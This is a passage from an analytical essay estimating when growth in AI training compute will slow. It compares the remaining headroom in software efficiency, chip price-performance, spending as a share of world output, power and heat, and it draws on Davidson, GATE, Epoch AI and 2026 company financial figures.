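Multiplying the low figures gives 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the factors may overlap.

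### Objections and replies

Both sides of the comparison with the brain are uncertain. Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so any figure in FLOP/s depends on a judgement about how much of their activity matters. If the true figure were 100 times lower, human learning would be 100 times more efficient and the gap would grow by two orders of magnitude. The range of two to six orders of magnitude allows for an error of this size.

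Counting only a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and developers would have to find something equally good before their models could learn as efficiently as a child. Davidson and Houlden point out that the genome, which encodes the brain's learning algorithm, contains only about 10^9 bits, so the algorithm can't be very long. But a short algorithm can still be very hard to find. The brain shows that such efficiency is possible, which is enough for estimating a ceiling but not for estimating how much research it would take to reach it.

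The figures for efficiency beyond the brain's are much weaker. The Chinchilla rule describes one kind of network trained on text, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different rule. Counting one piece of data a second is also arbitrary, since the senses deliver far more. If each second counted as 1,000 pieces, the shortage would fall from a factor of 2 million to a factor of 2,000.

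Critics have asked why a better learning algorithm should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times and not 300 or three million, since known physical laws barely constrain the answer. Davidson largely conceded the point. He had asked various people for ways efficiency could improve beyond the brain and for guesses at the size of each gain, then had others review the results. He now thinks the true uncertainty is wider than the paper's range. The published version describes the distance to the limit as "a massive remaining uncertainty" and says some factors could exceed their upper estimates.

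He still thinks the exercise is informative, because readers can check the reasons behind the factors for data and human variation, and because even a guess can show that there are several plausible ways to improve on the brain. That seems a fair argument that the ceiling is some way above human learning, but it doesn't justify the upper figure of 10, which remains after an informal cut of four orders of magnitude.

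There is also a case for a much lower number. Davidson and Houlden note that they expect far larger gains than those Epoch AI has documented, the biggest of which was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI could improve its own software more than about tenfold in a self-sustaining burst. This doubt concerns how far progress would get without more compute for experiments, so the ultimate limit could still be far off. But a practical limit like this would have much the same effect on a forecast of the next few years.

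These numbers differ enough to determine whether the ceiling matters this decade or only later this century. Suppose software initially improves 3× a year. With the logarithmic damping used in *GATE*, the growth rate would halve after about 17 years if the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude away, and after about 18 months if it were one order of magnitude away.

### How fast software is improving

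Measurements of progress can't locate the limit on software efficiency, but they might show whether gains are slowing as they would near it. The published estimates noted earlier put the yearly gain for language models between 3× and 60×, and other estimates are lower still. They differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute, 2012–2023, rebuilt from known innovations | 2.1× |
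| Tadepalli, pooled | Four estimates of efficiency on fixed tasks | 2.5× |
| Tadepalli, main input | Compute to answer graduate-level science questions at a fixed score | 3.2× |
| Genewein and colleagues | Training compute for modern models | about 6× |

Tadepalli gives a wide plausible range for the pooled estimate, from 1.5× to 7.5× a year. The estimate's main input comes from the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This input therefore measures the cost of running a model, while most of the other figures concern training.

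Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The first row comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that progress. They removed one modern component at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, multiply to 21.7×, but a model with all the improvements together was only 7.9× as efficient, because their effects partly overlapped.

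Including published estimates for improvements that the experiments left out, such as mixture-of-experts and better data, raised the total to about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×. Most of the shortfall disappeared when the team extrapolated to the size of 2023 training runs. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer gave a 352× gain. Following the Chinchilla rule instead of an earlier rule that made models too large for their data gave 3.7×, and everything else gave 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,400×.

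The 352× figure could be far off because it extrapolates well beyond the experiments. The small-scale result is more reliable, and it suggests that the many modest refinements since 2017 have added little. If the transformer accounts for about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, most of the historical progress came from one exceptional discovery, and a smooth growth rate is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

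Measured progress in software efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with size. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

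*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, is even more sceptical. It puts the gain from better core learning algorithms since 2018 at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. It counts engineering work separately, such as using chips more fully and storing numbers in fewer bits. These improvements have clear limits, since a chip cannot be more than 100% busy and a number needs at least one bit. Developers also have to repeat the work for each new generation of chips, which can look like continuous progress when it only restores the earlier efficiency.

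The post tests its account on nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2's performance. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. The author guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, engineering 2.5× and better data 8×, with the numbers chosen to fit the total. If they are roughly right, software improved 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9× a year. Without the better data, it would have improved about 1.4× a year.

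It is hard to establish how much data contributes. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which a new dataset made training about 10 times more efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nanochat on a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. The gains from such filtering are limited, because eventually only good pages are left. Text that stronger models write for weaker ones is less limited, but someone must first train the stronger model.

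### Why old tasks show slower gains

GPT-2 is an old target, and efficiency gains on old targets tend to look slower. In image recognition, for example, Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. It halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Epoch AI followed the best systems as they improved and found a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5× a year.

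One reason is that larger computers let researchers discover methods that were useless or untestable before. Davidson and Houlden suggest that each new scale brings its own easy improvements. Measuring progress by the compute needed to reach an old performance target misses most of these improvements, because that compute shrinks as algorithms improve. The discovery of the Chinchilla rule fits this description. The earlier rule did little harm in small training runs, and researchers needed many expensive runs to expose its error.

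Existing methods can also become more valuable at larger scales without anyone improving them. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at the compute scale of 2025 than at the 2018 scale, and nobody invented anything between those years. A study of frontier models that used LSTMs as its baseline would find a tenfold efficiency gain over seven years, or 39% a year. On a task that needed only 2018 levels of compute, the measured gain would be zero.

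Algorithms for old tasks may also be closer to the minimum compute those tasks require. Matching AlexNet takes some minimum amount of compute, and each halving brings algorithms closer to it. Frontier models keep getting more capable, so researchers have had less time to reduce the compute needed for each new level of capability. Researchers probably also pay less attention to old tasks, because few people still get credit for training a 2012 image classifier with less compute. The slower rate on old tasks is therefore weak evidence that software in general is near its limit.

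Language models complicate this pattern because their largest efficiency gains are below the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000×, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5× more efficient over the same period. The two figures measure different things, however. The 8,000× figure also includes techniques that only one developer has and features of individual models, so it reflects the most efficient models at each level, while the 7.5× figure is an average across all developers. Distillation may also explain some of the difference.

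### Signs of a slowdown

The overall estimates show no slowdown. The 2024 analysis by Ho and others implied a gain of about 2.8× a year up to 2023. Several later estimates are higher, but they aren't good evidence of acceleration because the methods and models differ and the ranges overlap. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for newer methods and larger budgets arriving together could reduce the 22,000× figure by about a factor of ten. With errors this large, the growth rate of software efficiency could have halved since 2023 without anyone being able to tell.

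There is better evidence that one source of growth, refinements to the transformer, has slowed. Most of the refinements since 2017 have been small, and the experiments found that a modern transformer improves with scale at almost the same rate as an old one. Other kinds of progress have taken their place. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. These models cost much more to run, however. Total growth can therefore continue even as refinements to the transformer stop contributing much, just as chip designers turned to more processors when clock speeds stopped rising.

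The overall pace of progress would probably slow without more compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and predicts that progress will slow significantly if developers have to rely more on better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a halt in scaling could prevent researchers from discovering an advance as important as the transformer, since a method that works best in huge training runs may look mediocre, or even harmful, in small ones. In that case, software progress would slow for lack of compute while efficiency was still far below its limit.

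Differences between developers suggest that software efficiency can still improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that one company may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability, and that efficiency also varies a good deal between models from the same company. The less efficient developers could become more than ten times as efficient by catching up with the most efficient one. It is still unknown how much further the most efficient developer can improve.

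## The limit on the share of output spent on compute

Spending is probably closer to its limit than compute price or software efficiency. Spending on AI compute is about 0.7% of world output in 2026, so at the economy's present size it could rise at most 140-fold, even if people bought nothing else. The practical limit is much lower. Once the share stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

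### Three shares that can stop rising

The cost of a training run depends on how much of its output the world devotes to AI compute and on how much of that compute goes to one run:

run's share of output = AI's share of output × run's share of AI compute

Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion while the world spends $900 billion a year on AI compute. The run then accounts for 0.11% of that spending and 0.0008% of world output. If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing 3.5× a year and total spending on AI compute 1.7× a year, the largest run's share of that spending doubles every year. It reaches 10% after about six years and 100% after about nine.

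Developers would have to stop raising the fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run well before it reached 100%, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and because they compete with one another for supply. After that, spending on the largest run could grow only as fast as total AI spending, and once AI's share of output also stopped rising, only as fast as the economy. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest run grew fivefold a year until developers could no longer raise the fraction of chips they used for it, and 2.5-fold a year afterward.

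Training runs are still far from that point. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which puts the total at about $19 billion. Even a single run that used all of it would have taken only roughly 3% of the world's AI spending and 0.02% of world output.

### The level in 2026

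Company accounts show how much the world spends on AI compute, but the same dollar can appear in several of them. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, the rent helps pay for equipment that Google has already recorded as capital spending. A chip supplier also records part of that capital spending as revenue. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to count each chip and building once, when its first owner buys it.

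Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, up from the total of a little over $630 billion they planned in February (Fortune, 2026). Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes about 75% of capital spending by these four companies and Oracle to AI.

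Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter partly overlaps with these figures. Tom's Hardware reports that $107.6 billion came from data centres. The largest cloud companies paid $60.1 billion of that, which is already in their capital spending. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses, and belongs in the total. These customers also need buildings and power equipment, so the table applies Google's third-quarter split to them, with 35% of infrastructure spending going to data centres and 65% to servers and networking.

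| Spending on AI compute | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 75% of the four companies' capital spending | $157.5 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales to other customers | $47.5 billion |
| Data centres for those chips | $25.6 billion |
| Total | $230.6 billion |

At that rate the world spends about $920 billion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, so this spending is 0.73% of output. The output figure is reliable, since the IMF's figure for 2025, $118.2 trillion, is almost identical to the World Bank's $118.4 trillion in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026).

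The numerator is less certain. If AI accounts for 90% of the four companies' capital spending, the share is 0.83%. The total also leaves out Chinese-made chips and some sales by Nvidia's competitors. But some of Nvidia's smaller customers lease their chips to Microsoft and other large companies, which may record the leases as their own capital spending. A figure of 0.7% is reasonable, and implies slightly less spending than Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending on AI would approach $1 trillion in 2026.

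Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments are about as large as the world's yearly investment in AI, but they don't belong in this total. They extend over many years, and only about $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Anthropic has promised about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and both companies will use the money to recover the cost of their data centres. Google has $924 billion of purchase commitments, and Nvidia has $390 billion. Adding Anthropic's, Google's and Nvidia's commitments would give $2.2 trillion, but much of that would come from counting the same machines more than once, at different stages of production and use.

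### How long the present pace can last

The IMF's projections imply that world output will grow about 4.6% a year in dollar terms, including inflation, from 2026 to 2031. Spending that grows 70% a year, the pace Epoch AI found for the largest technology companies, would therefore multiply AI's share of output by about 1.6 each year. The table shows how many years the share would take to rise from 0.7% to each of three levels.

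| Yearly growth in spending | 1% of output | 3% of output | 10% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.3 years | 5.4 years | 9.9 years |
| 70% | 0.7 years | 3.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 84% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |

The top row uses Fitzgerald's expectation that the four companies will spend about $1 trillion in 2027, and the bottom row uses their spending growth over the past year. The starting level matters much less than the growth rate. If the share is already 0.83%, each date in the middle row comes about four months earlier.

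If spending on compute kept growing 70% a year, it would reach 3% of world output in late 2029 and 10% in 2032. If the share stopped rising at either level, growth in spending would fall to less than 5% a year. The fall would be gradual if the share levelled off slowly, but it would have to happen eventually, because at 70% a year spending would equal all of world output in about ten years.

### How much earlier projects took

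Large past projects give some idea of what share of its output a society will agree to spend. Their costs are usually compared with one country's output, and the figures below are approximate.

| Project | Peak year | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | 1944 | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme (US) | 1966 | 0.4% |
| Railway building (Britain) | 1847 | 7% |
| Military spending (US) | 1944 | 40% |

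For a fair comparison, AI spending should also be measured as a share of national output. Zee News' *China, Germany Or Japan* gives the IMF's projection of US output in 2026 as $31.8 trillion. Three quarters of the four companies' planned capital spending is about $550 billion, or 1.7% of that. The companies build some of their data centres abroad, so the share spent in the US is lower, but it is probably still several times the peak share for Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

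AI has therefore already passed the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the two projects people most often compare it with. Both are poor guides to the limit anyway, because they had fixed goals and earned no revenue. Every extra dollar had to come from taxes, and there was little reason to spend more once the bomb worked and astronauts had landed on the Moon.

Britain's railways are a better comparison, since private investors paid for them in the hope of profit. Investment rose far above anything a peacetime government has put into a single technology, then fell by more than half within three years as railway shares collapsed. Profit-seeking investment can reach a high share of output because it pays for itself when it succeeds, but investors can also leave quickly. Britain could stop building railways and keep using the network for decades, whereas AI chips need replacing within a few years.

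The share of output spent on one purpose can rise quickly in wartime. American military spending went from under 2% of output in 1940 to about 40% in 1944, more than doubling its share each year on average. The government did this by rationing consumer goods and converting car factories to make tanks and aircraft. Much of the money went on soldiers' pay. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might do something similar, but companies can't ration their customers' consumption.

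Without such powers, investors have to draw on the world's savings. All investment, including houses, roads and factories, takes roughly a quarter of world output. Spending 3% of world output on AI would use about an eighth of that investment, and spending 10% would use two fifths. At 10%, people would have to build far less of everything else or save much more of their income.

### The earnings that investors would need

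A higher share is possible if the chips earn enough. The earnings they need depend on how quickly spending is growing as well as on how much owners spend. Let I be yearly spending on compute, g its growth rate, δ the rate at which equipment loses value, and r the return that investors require. If spending has grown steadily, the equipment in use is worth I/(g + δ). After paying for power, staff and other running costs, its owners need to earn

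earnings = I × (r + δ) / (g + δ)

*GATE* puts δ at about 30% a year. Growth of 70% a year is a continuous rate of 53%. If investors want a 10% return, the required earnings are (0.10 + 0.30)/(0.53 + 0.30), or about 48% of current spending. With spending at $920 billion, that is about $440 billion a year.

If spending then grows only as fast as the economy, the denominator falls to about 0.345 and the required earnings rise to 116% of spending. Rapid growth keeps the requirement low because owners have accumulated little equipment relative to what they are buying. Spending can therefore look affordable during a boom even if nobody could afford to maintain its final level.

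At 3% of output, the steady requirement would be 3.5% of world output, or about $5 trillion a year in 2029, and at 10% it would be 11.6%. By Davidson's rough method, automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth about a tenth of output, because about half of world output pays for human labour. Sellers rarely capture all the value of a product. If AI companies kept half of it, they would have to automate about 14% of cognitive tasks to support a 3% share, and about 46% to support a 10% share. Running costs would raise both figures.

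Revenue is still far from these levels, but it is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year, and its revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times that of a year earlier. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google and Meta also use AI to sell more advertising, and that return doesn't appear as AI revenue. Meta expects the cost of running its AI system Muse to fall by more than a factor of ten within a year, and is counting on this to make Muse profitable.

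For now, the four companies' spending is outpacing the cash their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, and was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an analyst's projection that the four will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash. That projection may be too low, because if Fitzgerald is right about 2027, they will spend nearly $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone.

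The companies can borrow to fill such a gap, and IEEE ComSoc noted in late 2025 that they were increasingly doing so. But lenders and shareholders have become more selective. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in one day in July 2026 after strong cloud growth, while Meta's stock fell nearly 8% after a weak sales forecast. These reactions suggest that investors will support spending a higher share of output on compute where they can see revenue, and that the practical limit on that share could fall suddenly if revenue disappoints.

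### Why money doesn't buy compute in proportion

A buyer who doubles spending overnight will not get twice as many chips, because suppliers need time to expand. *GATE* represents this with an adjustment cost. Let u be the new compute installed in a year divided by the compute already in use. The price per unit, relative to a market without bottlenecks, is

price factor = ((1 + a·u)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·u)

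where a sets the size of the effect and χ sets how sharply it rises. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, which means that total cost increases more than quadratically when expansion is fast.

If χ = 3 and a = 1, for example, a world that only replaced the 30% of its compute lost each year would pay 1.33 times the basic price, while one that installed as much in a year as it already had would pay 2.33 times. The premium depends on a, but in any case part of a rapid rise in spending goes on higher prices, and the premium shrinks when the build-out slows. A forecast that assumes a constant price therefore overstates both how much compute a spending boom buys and the damage when the boom ends.

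Buyers were paying this kind of premium in 2026. Anthropic normally books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand outgrew what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Chip factories are among the slowest parts of the supply chain, taking 1.6 to 2.2 years to build according to *GATE*. If demand grows 70% a year, a manufacturer has to plan a new factory for a market 2.3 to 3.2 times as large as the current one. If growth stops before the factory opens, there will be a glut. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to build less than their customers ask for, unless the customers share the risk. Nvidia shares it by committing to purchases in advance. It has agreed to buy $203 billion of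 supplies and capacity in its 2028 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 1.7 times its current annual production costs, based on the latest quarter.

### What fast depreciation does to a plateau

Equipment that depreciates by 30% a year loses half its value in about two years. Google spreads the cost of servers over six years in its accounts. Chips often run for longer than two years, but newer chips reduce the value of older ones.

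This makes a high share expensive to sustain. To maintain computing equipment worth 3% of output, owners would have to spend 0.9% of output on replacements every year. For a railway of the same value that lasted 50 years, they would spend about 0.06% a year.

Depreciation also affects how the stock of compute grows after spending levels off. In *GATE*, the stock grows by whatever the year's spending buys, minus depreciation. If spending grows 70% a year and FLOP per dollar 49%, the stock eventually grows about 2.5× a year. If spending then suddenly goes flat, the stock keeps growing at that rate at first, because most of it is recent and purchases are still large compared with it. The rate falls to about 1.8× after one year and 1.6× after two, then settles at 1.49×, the pace of hardware improvement.

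The calculation ignores adjustment costs. Including them would soften the slowdown further, because prices would fall as the build-out slowed. Either way, growth in the world's stock of compute would slow a year or two after spending did. A developer that depends on new chips for each training run would notice sooner.

### Power and heat

AI spending also requires electricity. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the equipment in Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $4.3 billion. If 65% of the world's $920 billion of AI spending goes on equipment at that price, a year's purchases would need about 14 gigawatts, or 0.4% of the electricity the world uses. Older systems cost much less per megawatt, so the figure may be higher.

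If AI spending reached 10% of today's output, the hardware bought each year would need about 190 gigawatts. Once hardware was being retired as fast as it was bought, AI would use about 550 gigawatts, or 16% of current world electricity. Power's share of computing costs has been rising, so a given level of spending would probably require more electricity than these figures suggest. The world's grid has never had to grow this fast for one industry. Electricity could therefore hold AI spending below 10% of output even if investors were willing to pay, unless developers built their own power plants as fast as their data centres.

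Forethought used electricity to estimate how far chip production could expand on Earth. In early 2025, data centres consumed 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI's share was 0.1% to 0.3%. Forethought assumed this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. Solar power could then increase the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply AI's energy use by about 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

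Spending since then has used up some of the first factor. If AI now uses about 0.5% of world electricity, as the purchases above imply, its share can grow only 20- to 60-fold before reaching 10% to 30%. At 70% growth a year, that would take six to eight years. The factor of 3,000 is physically possible, but it would require covering much of the planet with solar panels, and it is a poor guide to what anyone could build within a few decades.

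*GATE* bases its physical limit on heat, because chips that released too much would warm the planet. It caps AI's energy use at 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth and assumes an efficiency of 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, which gives a maximum of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That efficiency is close to the CMOS limit for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the maximum would be less than a tenth as high.

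The limit takes effect gradually. If C is the maximum and Q is the installed compute, the usable amount is Q/(1 + Q/C). About 9% of installed compute is unusable when it equals a tenth of the maximum, and half is unusable when it equals the maximum.

Forethought's and *GATE*'s limits are nearly the same. One per cent of incoming sunlight is about 1,700 terawatts, and 10% to 30% of 3,000 times today's electricity is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts. The agreement is partly luck, since the modellers chose round numbers for both percentages. Heat may be less of a constraint than *GATE* assumes. The ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it, so a solar-powered data centre adds only the heat from any extra sunlight its panels absorb. With fusion or nuclear power, all of the heat would be additional.

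The heat limit is unlikely to matter soon. The chips bought in a year at the late-2026 rate could perform about 6 × 10^30 four-bit operations a year, less than a ten-millionth of what the heat limit allows. At the economy's present growth rate, AI spending would exceed world output long before chips reached that limit.

### If AI makes the economy grow faster

All these dates assume that world output grows at its usual pace. But AI could raise output, and a fixed share of a larger output would buy more compute. If AI eventually made the economy grow 30% a year, a rate Davidson uses to mark a radical transformation, compute spending at a fixed share of output would rise tenfold in about nine years, compared with 51 years at 4.6% growth. Both *GATE* and Davidson's model include this feedback, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

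As AI automates work and raises output, AI spending can grow without taking a larger share of output, but this effect is small until AI does a large part of the world's work. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would raise output by about 10%. At a fixed share, AI spending would also rise by 10%, and it now grows that much in a little over two months. For spending to keep growing 70% a year at a fixed share, the whole economy would have to grow 70% a year.

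AI is affecting growth figures for 2026, so far mainly through the building of data centres. The IMF expects world output to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after inflation, and credits AI investment for much of the slight improvement in its forecast, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of higher investment. An economist at Oxford Economics quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) expects growth to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending.

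Such growth can't lift the ceiling for long, because it depends on the share continuing to rise. National accounts count a new data centre as output in the year a company builds it. If AI spending rose 70% in a year and reached 3% of output, the increase alone would account for about 1.2% of output, less whatever other investment it displaced. Once the share levelled off, nearly all of that contribution would disappear, and the economy would grow more slowly just when AI spending had come to depend on its growth. Only higher productivity from AI doing useful work could replace the lost growth.

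AI that replaced workers would also raise the share of output that investors were willing to spend on compute. Companies could pay for it with money that now goes to wages, which make up about half of world output, so spending well above 10% of output could be profitable. For this to happen, AI would have to do physical work as well as office work, or make the remaining human labour far more productive. At the present pace, spending would reach 3% of output in about three years, so AI would have to be transforming the economy by around 2030 to prevent a slowdown at that level.

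## What happens when one limit binds before the others

At present growth rates, spending would reach a practical limit in 3 to 6 years, chips in 9 to 18, and software probably later. Chips and software will therefore still have room to improve when spending growth ends. Their progress may slow anyway, because much of the money for research comes from the same companies and investors that pay for compute, and because software researchers need compute for their experiments.

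### The order of the limits

The table compares the room left in each factor with its current growth. A training run's size also depends on how long it lasts and how much of the world's compute its developer controls, so the table includes rows for these too.

| Factor | Room left | Yearly growth | Years to the limit at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest training runs | up to about 9 months | 1.4× | about 1 |
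| Two leading developers' share of AI compute | 4× (20% to 80%) | 1.33× | 5 |
| AI compute's share of world output | 4× to 14× (0.7% to 3% or 10%) | 1.6× | 3 to 5.5 |
| FLOP per dollar, 16-bit | 30× to 1,100× | 1.49× | 9 to 18 |
| Software efficiency | 10^9 to 10^15 | 3× to 10× | 9 to 31 |

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer can start later with better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from about 5× a year to between 2.5× and 3×.

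Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. To keep growing 4× a year after that, they would need world spending on AI compute to rise about 2.7× a year, even with chips improving 49% a year.

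Growth in FLOP per dollar could slow as early as growth in spending if the more pessimistic estimates are right. With only a 30-fold gain left and logarithmic damping, it would halve in about six years, around the time spending reached 10% of output. Software progress would slow that early only if software were much closer to its ceiling than the main estimate suggests. If only a tenfold gain remained, growth of 3× a year would use it up in about two years. Measurements of software progress are too noisy to rule this out, but they give no particular reason to expect it.

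### Will spending stop growing first?

Stock analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies to level off well before it reaches 3% of world output. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the investment company Vanguard, puts their capital spending at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. The consensus then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030, which is less than 1% of projected world output.

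Cash flow data give some support to this view. In mid-2026, these companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, according to Epoch AI estimates reported by The Next Web (2026). On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, and free cash flow did turn negative at Amazon, Google and Meta that quarter.

But the consensus forecast has been unreliable even a few months ahead. The forecast for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. A flat forecast from 2027 to 2030 may only reflect analysts' reluctance to extrapolate rapid growth, so it is weak evidence of an actual limit.

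Companies can also borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lent $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover part of the losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at leading developers.

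That seems right for the next year or two. Whether the arrangement can grow much larger is less clear, because it relies on suppliers with strong credit. Broadcom's exposure on this one deal could reach $29 billion. Broadcom and two investment firms want to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would cost roughly $700 billion at the price of the first deal. Spending is still the factor most likely to saturate first, but the evidence from lenders makes a date around 2030 more likely than the analysts' date of 2027.

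### From spending to research

Chip designers pay for research largely out of sales, and AI developers pay for it out of revenue and investors' money. If spending on AI stops growing quickly, research budgets will probably grow more slowly too. Progress in chips and software would then slow even if both were far from their own limits.

Davidson's 2023 estimates of the returns to research (r), about 5 for chips and 1.25 for software, illustrate the size of the effect. If cumulative software research grows 25% a year, efficiency grows 1.25 times as fast, or about 31% a year. If research grows only 3% a year, roughly in line with the economy, software growth eventually falls to about 4%. At the same 3%, chips would improve 15% a year. (These are continuous rates, which add without compounding.)

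The fall takes time because progress depends on all the research done so far. Suppose that annual research grows at rate n and the cumulative total at rate q. Then

rate of change of q = q × (n − q)

When n drops from 25% to 3%, q starts at 25% and falls towards 3%. The table follows software growth as this happens.

| Years after research slows | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of software efficiency |
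|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 12% | 15% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 20 | 6% | 7% |
| Long run | 3% | 4% |

The software growth rate halves in just under five years if doubling the research done in a year doubles that year's progress (λ = 1 in the research law). With λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, which give the same r of 1.25, halving would take about 12 years.

The lag is much shorter if research has been growing very fast, because most of the cumulative total is then recent. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth in research input and an r of about 1. With those figures, the pace of software progress would halve in about 11 months if research input suddenly stopped growing.

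Chip research has grown more slowly, so its lag is longer. If r is 5 and chips improve 49% a year, cumulative research must be growing about 8% a year. If annual research then stopped growing, the growth rate of FLOP per dollar would take 12.5 years to halve. With the lower r of 1.8 used in *GATE*, it would take about 4.5 years. The delay is similar when research speeds up. Davidson found that if growth in annual chip research jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative research takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. Some of the benefit of the current boom in chip sales may therefore arrive only in the 2030s.

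If spending also grows 3% a year, the three long-run rates in Davidson's illustration add up to 22%, so effective compute would take more than ten years to rise tenfold. If spending stopped growing but chips and software kept their present pace, with software at 3× a year, the same gain would take about a year and a half. A spending slowdown can therefore matter much more through its effect on research than through the loss of spending growth itself.

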